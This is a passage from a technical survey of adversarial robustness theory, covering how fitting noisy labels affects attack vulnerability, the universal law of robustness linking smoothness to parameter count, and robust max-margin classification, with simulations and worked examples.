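Tolerances above a constant times √(log n) do not increase the order of magnitude of the error under attack. Peng and Yang call this the low interpolation regime, but such a model barely fits the noise, because its tolerance must be at least comparable to the largest noise value. Among 10,000 noise values, the largest is typically about 4σ in absolute value. For tolerances that grow more slowly than √(log n), the extra error under attack is at least min(nεᵈ, 1) times a factor that shrinks more slowly than any power of n. Leaving a moderate training error at every point is therefore not enough to restore the best rate, unless the attack is extremely small.

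The result applies to any neural network whose squared training errors add up to at most a constant times σ². Peng and Yang conclude that no improvement in architecture can make such a network optimally robust.

### The bound in simulations

In their first simulation, Peng and Yang draw 80 inputs uniformly from [−2, 2] and add noise of variance 0.5 to the function x³ − x. They compare an ordinary local polynomial, two versions of it whose values at the training inputs are moved towards the labels, and three methods that fit the labels exactly. The table gives the median adversarial risk over 100 repetitions.

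| Method | Tolerance t | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | none | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, moved towards the labels | 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, moved further | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with singular weights | 0 | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer network | 0 | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three models differ only at the training inputs, so they have the same standard risk, but their adversarial risk rises as the tolerance tightens. The singular-weight fit is nearly as accurate as the ordinary polynomial without an attack, but about five times worse under attack.

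Recovered noise accounts for most of that increase. At ε = 0.05, an adversary can reach two training inputs on average. If the largest noise value at those inputs were the only error, the adversarial risk would be about 0.73, close to the measured 0.827.

With more data, an attacker can reach more noisy labels. For the function x + cos(3x) and ε = 0.1, going from 80 to 300 samples lowers the ordinary polynomial's adversarial risk from 0.191 to 0.121 but raises the singular-weight fit's from 1.233 to 2.246. Peng and Yang call this increase the curse of sample size. The same calculation predicts risks of 1.17 and 2.20 for the singular-weight fit.

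They also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict cars' fuel consumption in the Auto MPG dataset, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. With weight and horsepower as the only features, each scaled to [0, 1], the standard risk rose from 0.595 after 30 epochs to 0.681 after 1,000. The adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. All four figures are medians over 100 random splits, measured against the test labels. The final adversarial figure has a standard error of 1.2, so the size of the increase is quite uncertain. Adversarial risk was lowest after 20 epochs and standard risk after 30, which suggests stopping earlier if robustness matters. With all seven features, the adversarial risk grew less relative to the standard risk.

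### When is a training input within reach?

The Auto MPG experiment with two features is a favourable case for the theory. If inputs are spread uniformly over the cube and the adversary can change every feature by up to ε, an average of about n(2ε)ᵈ training inputs are within reach. The table lists this number at ε = 0.1 for datasets of different sizes, along with the critical radius n^(−1/d).

| Data | n | d | n^(−1/d) | Training inputs within reach at ε = 0.1 |
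|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG, two features | 300 | 2 | 0.058 | 12 |
| Auto MPG, all features | 300 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| Size of MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 0.986 | 10^(−543) |
| A million small colour images | 1,000,000 | 3,072 | 0.995 | 10^(−2141) |

In the last row, the critical radius is 99.5 per cent of the width of the domain. Constants matter little here. A cube of radius ε has side 2ε, so a cube with half the critical radius holds one training input on average. Even a perturbation of that smaller radius would let an adversary turn a uniformly grey image into almost any other.

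Real images don't fill the cube. If they lay on a surface of lower dimension k, the critical radius would be closer to n^(−1/k). With a million images, k would have to be about 4 for this radius to fall to 0.03, a common radius for attacks on images. Peng and Yang acknowledge that higher dimension makes it easier for interpolators to keep their usual rate of convergence. Their bound holds for image networks too, but at realistic sample sizes and radii it is too small to explain why these networks are easy to attack.

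Even the result of the seven-feature experiment is hard to attribute to recovered noise alone. If the inputs were uniform, only about one test car in 250 would have a training car within reach of the perturbation. Either the cars cluster tightly or the network's fitted noise affects predictions well beyond the training inputs.

### Classifiers near mislabelled points

In classification, the adversary looks for a training input with the wrong label. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, suggested this as an explanation for adversarial examples. They assume that the inputs have a positive density on a closed and bounded domain, and that both labels have positive probability at every input. They consider an interpolating classifier whose average accuracy approaches the best possible, so that it disagrees with the best classifier only on a set whose probability tends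 to zero.

Their Theorem 5.1 shows that this set nevertheless comes arbitrarily close to every point of the domain. The proof covers the domain with finitely many balls of radius ε. With enough samples, each ball very likely contains a mislabelled training input. The interpolator is wrong at that input, so every point in the ball is within 2ε of an error. The theorem gives no rate, and the number of samples required depends on the distribution. A similar argument shows that interpolating regression cannot converge uniformly to the true function when the labels are noisy.

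Belkin and colleagues picture a small basin of misclassified points around each mislabelled input. The basins have little total probability, which would explain why random perturbations rarely change a network's output but optimised ones often do. But the proof uses only the training inputs, so the theorem also covers a classifier that is wrong only at those isolated points. The formal adversary can find such points, but an attack that follows gradients would almost certainly miss them.

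Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, supply a sample size. Adversarial risk here uses 0-1 loss. Suppose that K balls of radius ε/2 together hold a fraction c₁ of the data, that each holds at least c₂/K, and that each contains only one class. Each training label is flipped with probability η. If

n ≥ (K/(ηc₂)) log(K/q),

then with probability at least 1 − q, every classifier that fits all the labels has adversarial risk at least c₁. At this sample size every ball is likely to contain a mislabelled training input, and any two points of a ball are within ε of each other. With 100 equally likely balls that hold all the data, 1 per cent of labels flipped and q = 0.05, about 76,000 samples are enough to make every test input vulnerable.

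It is unclear why real data should form such balls. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, remove both the requirement that each ball hold enough data and the requirement that it contain a single class. Choose any closed and bounded region, let μ be its probability, and let K now be the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that cover it. If

n ≥ (8K/(μη)) log(2K/q),

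then with probability at least 1 − q every interpolating classifier has adversarial risk at least μ/4.

The factor of one quarter comes from two steps in the proof. The first step keeps only one of the two classes, which has at least half of the region's probability. The second drops every ball that contains less than 1/(2K) of that class's probability, and together the dropped balls contain less than half of it. Each remaining ball is likely to contain a mislabelled training input.

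The density assumption now enters through K. If the region is the whole unit cube and the adversary can change every feature by up to ε, K is about (1/ε)ᵈ, so the theorem again applies only when ε is at least roughly n^(−1/d). But if a tenth of the data lies in a cube of side ε, then K = 1 for that cube, and with η = 0.01 and q = 0.05, about 30,000 samples guarantee an adversarial risk of 0.025 in any dimension.

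### Image networks trained on wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether fitting wrong labels makes networks easier to attack. They first built an artificial problem from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. Each of the 4,000 training examples was one of these images with Gaussian noise added to every pixel, and they flipped a fraction η of the labels. They then trained a network with four fully connected layers and attacked it with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel.

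When the pixel noise had variance 0.1, the network could not distinguish the mislabelled images from the others and did not fit their wrong labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. At variance 0.5, it fitted every label, and test error rose while adversarial error rose more. Variance 0.3 gave the clearest case of benign overfitting with poor robustness. As the network began to fit wrong labels, test error stayed very low but adversarial error increased rapidly.

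In the network's last hidden layer, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class. They were also much rarer early in training, when the network had learned the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones. Sanyal and colleagues take these results as support for their theorem. But the theorem requires a mislabelled input within the attack's reach in pixel space, and no mislabelled image is that close here. At variance 0.3, two noisy copies of the same digit differ by about 0.8 in a typical pixel, while the attack can change each of the 784 pixels by only 0.25. The chance that a given training image is within reach is far below one in 10^100. The experiment is good evidence that fitting label noise causes fragility, but the mechanism looks more like the linear one, in which many weak features absorb the noise and an adversary shifts them all slightly.

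They gave random labels to a fraction of the training images in the full MNIST data and in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. As that fraction grew, adversarial error rose sharply and ordinary test error rose much more slowly, both for a convolutional network on MNIST and for three common architectures on CIFAR-10 (ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19).

Paleka and Sanyal calculate that covering arguments can't explain these results. For MNIST with ε = 0.2, they estimate that their theorem would need more than 10^784 samples. An exact count gives five cubes of side 0.2 along each axis, so K = 5^784, or about 10^548, which is also unattainable. Assuming that the data have a lower dimension k doesn't solve the problem. They read off an adversarial error of 80 per cent for DenseNet121 both at ε = 0.001 with 70 per cent label noise and at ε = 0.004 with 10 per cent.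 If the theorem explained this trade-off, 4ᵏ would have to be about 7, so CIFAR-10 would have a dimension of only about 1.4.

Sanyal and colleagues also report that adversarial training avoids fitting label noise, but their results support only the weaker claim that it avoids fitting some of it. With random labels on 15 per cent of MNIST, ordinary training fitted every label, while an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. Fifteen per cent of 60,000 images is 9,000, of which about 8,100 would have a wrong label, so the adversarially trained network apparently still fitted most of the wrong labels. In experiments on the original datasets, adversarially trained networks also misclassified unusual but correctly labelled training images. Sanyal and colleagues consider these errors partly responsible for the networks' lower test accuracy.

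### Robust interpolators in high dimension

A better proof could not lower the required sample size for all interpolators. Paleka and Sanyal construct a counterexample with inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions and an attack radius below 1/4. Their classifier equals the true one everywhere except at the training inputs, where it returns the given label. Even with 1.01ᵈ samples (about 20 trillion for d = 3,072), and at any rate of label noise below one, its adversarial risk tends to zero as d grows. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are about 1.4 apart, so a test input almost never has a training input within the attack radius. The true boundary cuts off a cap of the sphere with almost no probability, so attacks that cross it add almost nothing to the risk.

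An interpolator of noisy data can be robust if the data are sparse and the fitted noise affects only tiny neighbourhoods. Trained networks evidently generalise more widely from wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate the difference with data on a line in the plane. One class of interpolators gives the wrong label only at the mislabelled points, and its adversarial risk is of order ε. In the other class, each mislabelled point is at the foot of a T-shaped region that also gets the wrong label. The wide bar of the T runs parallel to the line at a height below ε, so an adversary can push any test input under the bar up into it. With only about 1/η samples, every interpolator in this class has an adversarial risk above a positive constant, although it errs on the line only at single points.

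They conjecture that for some distribution on the unit cube, every network that has one hidden layer of k units and fits noisy labels has adversarial risk above a constant once the number of samples n exceeds a polynomial in k and d, divided by η. They don't claim that networks learn T-shapes. A proof would replace the exponential dependence on dimension with a polynomial one. The required n could still grow with k, so the bound might not apply to very wide networks.

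Restricting the class of functions can also protect robustness by preventing interpolation. In a theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, inputs lie near integers on a line, and the true label is a parity function, which depends on whether a hidden set of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. The best-fitting parity function cannot reproduce the wrong labels, and it has zero standard and adversarial risk for ε below 1/4. A union of intervals can reproduce them and still have zero standard risk, but every union that does so has an adversarial risk of at least 0.1. This example also relies on dense data, since the data occupy few intervals relative to the number of samples. Sanyal and colleagues also find that removing wrong labels is not enough to make networks robust, and suspect that poor internal representations are part of the cause.

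### Random flips, chosen flips and human errors

These theorems assume that every label has the same chance of being wrong. A poisoner who chooses where the wrong labels go could presumably do more damage, and Paleka and Sanyal bound how much more. Their poisoner adds ηn mislabelled inputs, placed anywhere the data can occur, to a training set of n points. Random label flips at the same rate produce at least half as much adversarial risk as the poisoner does, provided that the randomly corrupted training set is larger by a factor of order log n and its test-time adversary can perturb inputs twice as far. The result counts only the risk near mislabelled inputs.

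Paleka and Sanyal describe random noise as almost as harmful as poisoning, but it can require far more samples and wrong labels. Suppose a poisoner exposes half of all test inputs by adding 100 mislabelled points to make a training set of 10,000. For a 95 per cent guarantee, the formula in their proof requires about 304,000 samples with random label noise, about 3,000 of them mislabelled. The guarantee also doubles the radius, which multiplies the volume within reach by 2ᵈ, a large concession in high dimension.

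Some noise does much less harm than random flips. In another example, half of the probability is spread over A intervals and the other half over B intervals, where B is much larger, so data in the second group are sparse. If random flips affect every interval, every interpolator has an adversarial risk above a positive constant once the number of samples is proportional to A, up to a logarithmic factor. If the same overall share of wrong labels is confined to the sparse intervals, some interpolator has a risk of only about A/B, because each wrong label there makes few test inputs vulnerable.

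To see which case is closer to practice, Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the majority vote of three human annotators sets each label. About 9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40 per cent of the CIFAR-100 labels are wrong. They trained ResNet34 networks to fit every label, and compared them with networks trained on the original labels and others trained on labels with the same share of random errors. On both datasets, random label errors led to higher adversarial error than human ones. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

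They attribute this to annotators making most of their mistakes on unusual images. In support, they find that mislabelled CIFAR-10 images have higher memorisation scores, meaning that a network's chance of predicting their given labels falls further when they are left out of training. The wrong labels themselves may partly explain the higher scores, though, since a network is unlikely to learn them from other images. Human errors also tend to confuse similar classes, so fitting them may distort a network less than fitting random labels does, even on ordinary images. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that results for random flips can overstate the harm from the errors people actually make.

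## Does smooth interpolation require more parameters?

In high dimension, an interpolator can confine the effect of a wrong label to the neighbourhood of its training input. But doing this for every training input takes many parameters. A smaller model has to fit the noise with features that also affect its predictions elsewhere, which tends to make those predictions change more steeply. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured how the smallest achievable Lipschitz constant depends on the size of the model.

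### One hidden unit for every training point

They consider n inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions, each labeled +1 or −1 by a coin flip. They conjecture that, with high probability, every network with one hidden layer of m units that fits all of these labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least a constant times √(n/m).

About n/d hidden units are enough to fit the labels, since each unit has about d adjustable weights. At that size the Lipschitz constant would be at least of order √d. Bringing it down to a constant would take about n units, one for each training point. That number is sufficient, because the network

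f(x) = Σ 10yᵢ·max(0, xᵢᵀx − 0.9)

fits every label. Each unit is active only in a small cap of the sphere around its own training input. In high dimension the caps do not overlap, so the slope on the sphere never exceeds 10.

Bubeck and colleagues also conjecture that networks of every intermediate size can achieve √(n/m), but their construction achieves only n/m, up to a logarithmic factor. They proved the lower bound in special cases, such as n close to d, and supported it with experiments on 10,000 random points in 10 to 5,000 dimensions. As d grew, the network's largest gradient stayed roughly constant with n hidden units but grew in proportion to √d with 10n/d units. They searched for the largest gradient among only 1,000 random points, so they may have missed steeper places.

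### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar bound for almost any kind of model. They make three main assumptions:

- The model has p parameters, none larger than a polynomial in n and d, and a small change in the parameters changes every output only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its average by much more than L/√d. Uniform inputs on the unit sphere satisfy this, as do Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d in every direction.
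- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise of average variance σ² > 0.

Suppose a model's mean squared training error is at most σ² − Δ, so that it fits the data below the noise level by a margin Δ. For an interpolator, Δ = σ². With high probability, every model in the class that fits this well satisfies

Lipschitz constant ≥ (Δ/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has about md parameters, which turns √(nd/p) back into √(n/m). A smooth fit therefore needs about nd parameters, whereas about n are enough for an exact fit without the smoothness.

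The proof has four steps.

1. A model that fits below the noise level must correlate with the noise. Write yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + ξᵢ, where g is the true function. The training error is the average of ξᵢ² + 2ξᵢ(g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)) + (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))². The first term averages about σ², the noise is uncorrelated with g, and the last term is never negative. The average of ξᵢf(xᵢ) must therefore be at least about Δ/2. Bubeck and Sellke use Δ/4, to allow for chance fluctuations.
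2. A single function chosen in advance rarely correlates this well. By isoperimetry, f(xᵢ) varies by only about L/√d, so the average of ξᵢf(xᵢ) is typically about σL/√(nd). The probability that it reaches Δ/4 is roughly exp(−C·ndΔ²/(σ²L²)) for some constant C.
3. Among N such functions, the probability that at least one succeeds is at most N times as large. A successful fit is therefore unlikely unless log N is at least of order ndΔ²/(σ²L²).
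4. A class with p bounded parameters contains infinitely many functions, but a finite grid of parameter values comes close to all of them. The logarithm of the grid's size is about p, up to a logarithmic factor. Substituting p for log N and solving for L gives the law.

The last step fails if parameters can be arbitrarily large, since one real number can then encode any amount of data. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that fits three quarters of the random labels with a much smaller Lipschitz constant than the formula would allow. Their theorem leaves the original two-layer conjecture open because the conjecture allows weights of any size. Peter (2026) reports in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* that Shmalo has since proved the conjectured lower bound, up to one logarithmic factor, for piecewise-linear activations such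 as ReLU.

Bubeck and Sellke's bound still applies to a large network that is compressed after training. If only s of the p parameters are nonzero, the bound holds with s in place of p, apart from a factor of log p.

### What a smooth fit can look like

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is essentially the best possible. Take a function b that falls smoothly from 1 at distance zero to 0 at distance one, and set

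f(x) = Σ yᵢ·b(‖x − xᵢ‖).

Random inputs on the unit sphere in high dimension are more than one unit apart, so a sum of bumps, one centered on each training input, can fit every label with a bounded slope. Its n(d + 1) parameters are the n training inputs, with d coordinates each, and their n labels. A model with fewer parameters, p in total, can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions. This shrinks the distances between them by a factor of about √(p/(nd)), so the bumps must be about √(nd/p) times steeper.

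This interpolator is smooth but useless for prediction, because a fresh input is about 1.4 away from every training input, and every bump is zero at that distance. If the true function is smooth, adding bumps of height ξᵢ to it would give an interpolator that is both accurate and smooth. The law only concerns whether the class contains such a function. It gives a necessary condition for robustness and doesn't imply that training a large enough model will find a smooth fit.

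Isoperimetry also restricts what a smooth function can predict. A function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 varies by only about 1/√d between new inputs, or about 0.04 in 784 dimensions. If the correct answers vary much more than that, the true function must be steep. The restriction is looser for mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, which Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also covers. A smooth function can be nearly constant within each component and still differ between components, for instance between images of different digits.

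A model can have a large Lipschitz constant and still have low adversarial risk, because the constant measures only the model's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that an interpolator can have an exponentially small average squared slope. Most test inputs are then too far from the steep regions for a small perturbation to reach them.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who adversarially trained networks of several sizes on MNIST. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to about 90 per cent at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95 per cent at roughly 3 million. MNIST's 60,000 training images have 784 pixels each but vary in far fewer independent ways. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, nd is between about 1 and 10 million. This range is closer to the observed sizes than the 60,000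 parameters given by the classical rule of one per training example.

They call this comparison highly speculative. They guess both the effective dimension and the noise level, which they equate with the couple of per cent of test images that good models misclassify. The law relates training error to the Euclidean Lipschitz constant, whereas Madry and colleagues measured accuracy on test images after attacks that changed every pixel slightly.

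The comparison also treats the unknown constant in the law as 1. Peter gives an explicit lower bound of (Δ/512)·√(nd/Q) for Gaussian-like inputs, where Q is p times a logarithm plus a small term. With MNIST's 60,000 images, all 784 dimensions and the largest possible Δ, this bound exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 45 parameters. The true threshold may be far higher, because Peter did not try to optimise the constants, but the proofs do not establish that a robust MNIST model needs millions of parameters.

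For ImageNet, with 14 million images of about 200,000 values each, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of values. Under their law, a robust model would then need 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the networks then trained for robustness had between 100 million and 1 billion. They suggest that robust ImageNet models may not have existed yet because the networks were too small. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would put the required number, nd, at about 600 million, within the range of the existing networks. They warn that such estimates may not measure the relevant dimension, because data confined to a smaller region behave as if they had more dimensions. Until someone determines the right value, we can't use the law to tell whether those networks were too small.

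### Other distributions and losses

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution of inputs on the unit ball. A function with Lipschitz constant L can then vary by about L instead of L/√d, so the lower bound on L drops to √(n/p). They infer that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, but a weaker lower bound does not show that such a fit exists. They also present the bound as confirming the two-layer conjecture for networks with polynomially bounded weights. However, the conjecture is stated in terms of hidden units, not parameters, so their bound is too small by a factor of √d to confirm it.

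The second bound, of order n^(1/d), holds for models of any size. It reflects the distance between neighbouring training inputs, n^(−1/d), which also determines when an adversary can reach a noisy label. For the sample size and dimension of MNIST, n^(1/d) is 1.01. The bound therefore matters only if d is small or n is exponentially large in d.

Bubeck and Sellke prove their main theorem for squared loss and only sketch an extension to other losses. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence*, extend it to every loss for which the best prediction is the average label given the input. These losses include cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. They split the training loss into a part that is never negative and several parts that average to zero. Only one of these zero-average parts depends on the model's outputs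 at individual training inputs, and isoperimetry controls it as before. Their result for cross-entropy requires every class to have a probability bounded away from zero at every input, which excludes data where some inputs determine the label. With K classes, their bound is also weaker by a factor of K.

For squared loss with K outputs, Peter reduces the factor lost in the bound to √K and removes it when the noise is independent of the input. Peter also proves versions of the law for inputs with heavier tails than a Gaussian and for inputs generated by a Markov chain, where each input depends on the previous one.

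### Why linear interpolators stay fragile as they grow

A hopeful reading of the law is that making a model larger also makes it more robust. Hao and Zhang claim to refute this conjecture. However, their review of earlier work describes Bubeck and his co-authors as proposing only that robustness needs overparameterization. Hao and Zhang's theorem is compatible with that weaker claim.

For linear models, the law even points to the same result. A linear model has one coefficient per feature, so p = d, and the lower bound for an interpolator is

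σ√(nd/p) = σ√n,

however many features the model has. Every new parameter comes with a new input dimension, so the model always has n times fewer parameters than a smooth fit requires. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, likewise conclude from p = d that interpolating linear regression cannot be robust.

The minimum-norm interpolator has almost exactly this slope. Its fitted noise has squared length nσ²/T. When the inputs have length 1 and equal variance in every direction, T = 1, so the fitted noise has length σ√n. Bubeck and colleagues had already used a similar calculation for random labels of ±1 to find a length of at most √(2n) when n is well below d.

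For instance, with 100 samples, noise variance 1 and 10,000 features of variance 1/10,000 each, the fitted noise has length about 10. A Lipschitz constant of order 1 would require about nd = 1 million parameters, but the model has only 10,000. With a million features and inputs still of length 1, the requirement rises to 100 million parameters, and the fitted noise still has length about 10.

The theorem is much less informative for the spectra that make overfitting benign, because they have a few strong directions along which a function of slope 1 varies far more than isoperimetry allows. In the earlier example with one strong direction of variance 1 and 10,000 weak ones, accounting for the strong direction reduces the theorem's lower bound on the slope to about 0.1, but the fitted coefficients have length 10.

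For linear models, though, the first step of the proof is enough on its own. If θ̂ fits every label exactly, the average of ξᵢxᵢᵀθ̂ is about σ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is also at most ‖θ̂‖ times the length of the average of ξᵢxᵢ. The noise terms are independent, so that length is about σ√(V/n), where V is the mean squared length of the inputs. Therefore, approximately,

‖θ̂‖ ≥ σ√(n/V).

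This holds for any spectrum and for every linear interpolator, not only the shortest. In the example, V is 2, which gives a lower bound of about 7. A nonlinear model with roughly a million parameters could fit the same 100 noisy labels by adding one bump per label, and its slope would not need to grow with n. The linear model is fragile because it has to fit the noise with the same slope everywhere.

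Hao and Zhang's theorem on wide two-layer networks is a better argument against the hopeful reading that enough parameters ensure robustness. In their example, the network has eⁿ hidden units, far more than a smooth fit requires, but its adversarial risk still diverges. This is consistent with the law, because having enough parameters is necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient.

### Random features and tangent kernels

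Bombari and colleagues study when the number of parameters necessary for robustness is also sufficient. They measure robustness at a typical test input z by the sensitivity ‖z‖·‖∇f(z)‖, which approximates how much the output can change when the input moves by a given fraction of its length. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, this measure doesn't depend on steep regions that test inputs rarely come near.

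The first model is a random-features model, a two-layer network whose hidden weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the m output weights. The training labels contain noise, the inputs have length √d, m grows faster than both n and d, and n grows more slowly than d^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors. If the activation function has a nonzero average slope under a standard Gaussian input, the minimum-norm fit has a sensitivity of at least order n^(1/6). This holds at any such width, although the universal bound √(nd/m) tends to zero once m grows faster than nd. When n is larger than d, the proof's estimates give a bound of order d/√n, which equals n^(1/6) at n = d^(3/2).

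A rough calculation shows why more width doesn't help. For nearly perpendicular inputs, the kernel of a very wide layer is close to a linear kernel plus a multiple of the identity, as with the Gaussian kernel, apart from a constant. Let a be the average slope of the activation and v the variance of its output. When n is well below d, the fitted noise contributes about

(a²/v)·σ√n

to the sensitivity, and the width no longer appears. The factor a²/v is the linear share of the kernel. It is about 0.93 for the activation tanh and zero for the activation z². In simulations with 1,000 input dimensions, Bombari and colleagues found that the sensitivity of the tanh model levelled off as the layer widened, while that of the z² model kept falling. They saw the same difference on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

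In their second model, training adjusts the hidden weights instead, in the neural tangent kernel regime. With an even activation such as z², which gives the same output for z and −z, the sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor. The model therefore becomes robust once it has somewhat more than nd parameters, which matches the universal lower bound. Bombari and colleagues conclude that two-layer networks can achieve the conjectured trade-off, although for their own measure of robustness. In simulations with tanh, the sensitivity levelled off at about ten times the value for z².

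The proof matches the lower bound only when the number of training examples n is at most of order m, and m is at most of order the input dimension d. This means there can't be many more training examples than input dimensions. By contrast, MNIST has about 77 times as many training images as pixels.

The theorem also doesn't cover accuracy, and the model probably predicts poorly. Since the inputs have length √d, a sensitivity of order 1 means a slope of order 1/√d, so under isoperimetry the model's predictions should barely vary between fresh inputs. By comparison, if the features have equal variances, a linear true function whose outputs have variance 1 has a sensitivity of √d. When n is well below d, this is more than the sensitivity that fitted noise of variance 1 adds to the random-features model. As in linear regression with equal variances, a model that is robust by this measure has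 learned very little about such a function.

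## When can a max-margin classifier fit noisy labels and stay robust?

A linear classifier that fits wrong labels also stores noise in many small coefficients, but an attack succeeds only if it pushes an input across the decision boundary. If the two classes are far enough apart, no small perturbation can do that. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that on such data a classifier can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still have nearly the lowest possible standard and adversarial risk.

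### Two clusters with a few wrong labels

In their model the true label ỹ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = ỹμ + ξ, so the inputs form two clusters centred at μ and −μ. The d coordinates of ξ are independent, with mean zero and light (sub-Gaussian) tails, and their total variance is at least a constant times d. At most a fraction η of the labels is wrong, and which ones are wrong may depend on the input. Chen and colleagues count errors against the given labels, so a classifier that always predicts the true label has a risk of up to η.

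They train by gradient descent from zero on the exponential loss at the worst perturbation of each input,

Σ exp(−yᵢxᵢᵀθ + ε‖θ‖_q),

where the attack radius is ε in the ℓp norm and ‖θ‖_q is the dual norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The direction of θ converges to that of the robust max-margin classifier. For Euclidean attacks this is also the direction of the ordinary max-margin classifier, so in that case the theorem describes ordinary training too.

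The theorem assumes, apart from the dependence on the failure probability, that

- d is at least a large constant times both n‖μ‖² and n² log n;
- ‖μ‖² is at least a large constant times both log n and ε‖μ‖_q;
- η is below a small constant;
- ε is bounded, and small enough that some linear classifier fits every perturbed training input.

Let B = (‖μ‖² − 4ε‖μ‖_q)/((C + ε)√d), where C and c are unspecified constants. For p ≤ 2, the fully trained classifier then satisfies, with high probability,

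standard risk ≤ η + exp(−cB²), and adversarial risk ≤ η + exp(−c(B − ε)²).

The second bound makes sense only if B exceeds ε. For a fixed radius, both exponentials go to zero when ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4). The first assumption also keeps ‖μ‖ from growing faster than d^(1/2). The theorem requires d to exceed n², so it doesn't cover the regime where d/n stays fixed, for which exact formulas exist.

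### How the classifier fits the wrong labels

At θ = 0 every training example has the same loss, so the first gradient step gives a multiple of

w = Σ yᵢxᵢ.

Each correctly labelled example adds μ plus noise to this sum, and each mislabelled one adds −μ plus noise. If each noise coordinate has variance 1, w is n(1 − 2η)μ plus a noise vector of length about √(nd). The signal grows in proportion to n, but the noise grows only like √n because the examples' noise vectors are nearly perpendicular.

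The sum can also fit the mislabelled examples, because each one's own noise is part of w. That noise has squared length about d, so for a mislabelled example

yᵢxᵢᵀw ≈ d − n(1 − 2η)‖μ‖².

When d is larger than n(1 − 2η)‖μ‖², the result is positive and the classifier fits the wrong label. The theorem therefore requires d to be large compared with n‖μ‖². The condition on n² ensures that the overlaps with the other examples' noise cannot outweigh d, even if they all have the same sign.

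Later steps give more weight to the examples with the highest loss, which are mostly the mislabelled ones. Chen and colleagues show that the largest loss stays within a constant factor of the smallest, so a small minority of wrong labels cannot reverse the classifier's direction. When d is far larger than n‖μ‖², the weights stay almost equal, and the unweighted sum is close to the max-margin classifier.

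The distance from a cluster centre to the boundary is μᵀw/‖w‖. For the plain sum in very high dimension, this is about

(1 − 2η)‖μ‖²√(n/d).

Chen and colleagues' B has no factor of √n, so their bound does not improve with more data. The factor disappears because the proof bounds the length of the trained vector by adding up the lengths of the examples, as if they all pointed in the same direction.

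### An example with 100,000 dimensions

With n = 100, d = 100,000, ‖μ‖² = 1,000, ten wrong labels and standard Gaussian noise, the sum w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is 80μ plus noise of length about 3,160, so its total length is about 4,050. Since μᵀw is about 80,000, a cluster centre lies about 20 from the boundary. The best classifier, which uses μ as its weight vector, has a boundary ‖μ‖, or about 32, from the centre. For a mislabelled example, yᵢxᵢᵀw is about 100,000 − 80,000 = 20,000, with random variation of about 4,000, so the sum fits all ten wrong labels.

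In this example n‖μ‖² equals d, so the theorem's first assumption fails for any constant above 1, and the max-margin classifier differs noticeably from the plain sum. If we treat the noise vectors as exactly perpendicular, the max-margin classifier gives each correctly labelled example a weight of 0.6 and each mislabelled one a weight of 1.4. The coefficient of μ is then 90 × 0.6 − 10 × 1.4 = 40. For a correctly labelled example, yᵢxᵢᵀw is 0.6 × 100,000 + 40 × 1,000 = 100,000. For a mislabelled one, it is 1.4 × 100,000 − 40 × 1,000 = 100,000. The weights are all positive and the training margins are all equal, as maximum margin requires. The length of w is about 2,610, which puts a cluster centre about 15 from the boundary.

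The table compares these classifiers, counting errors against the true labels.

| Classifier | Distance from cluster centre to boundary | Error under Euclidean attack, ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, w = μ | 31.6 | practically none |
| Max-margin, all labels correct | 22.4 | practically none |
| Plain sum, ten wrong labels | 19.8 | one in a million |
| Max-margin, ten wrong labels | 15.3 | 37% |

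A test input's distance from the boundary varies around these values with a standard deviation of 1. At a radius of 10, about 3 per cent of a typical input's length, even the max-margin classifier trained on ten wrong labels errs on only about one input in 20 million. Fitting the wrong labels reduces the typical distance from 22 to 15, but this matters only when the attack radius approaches 15.

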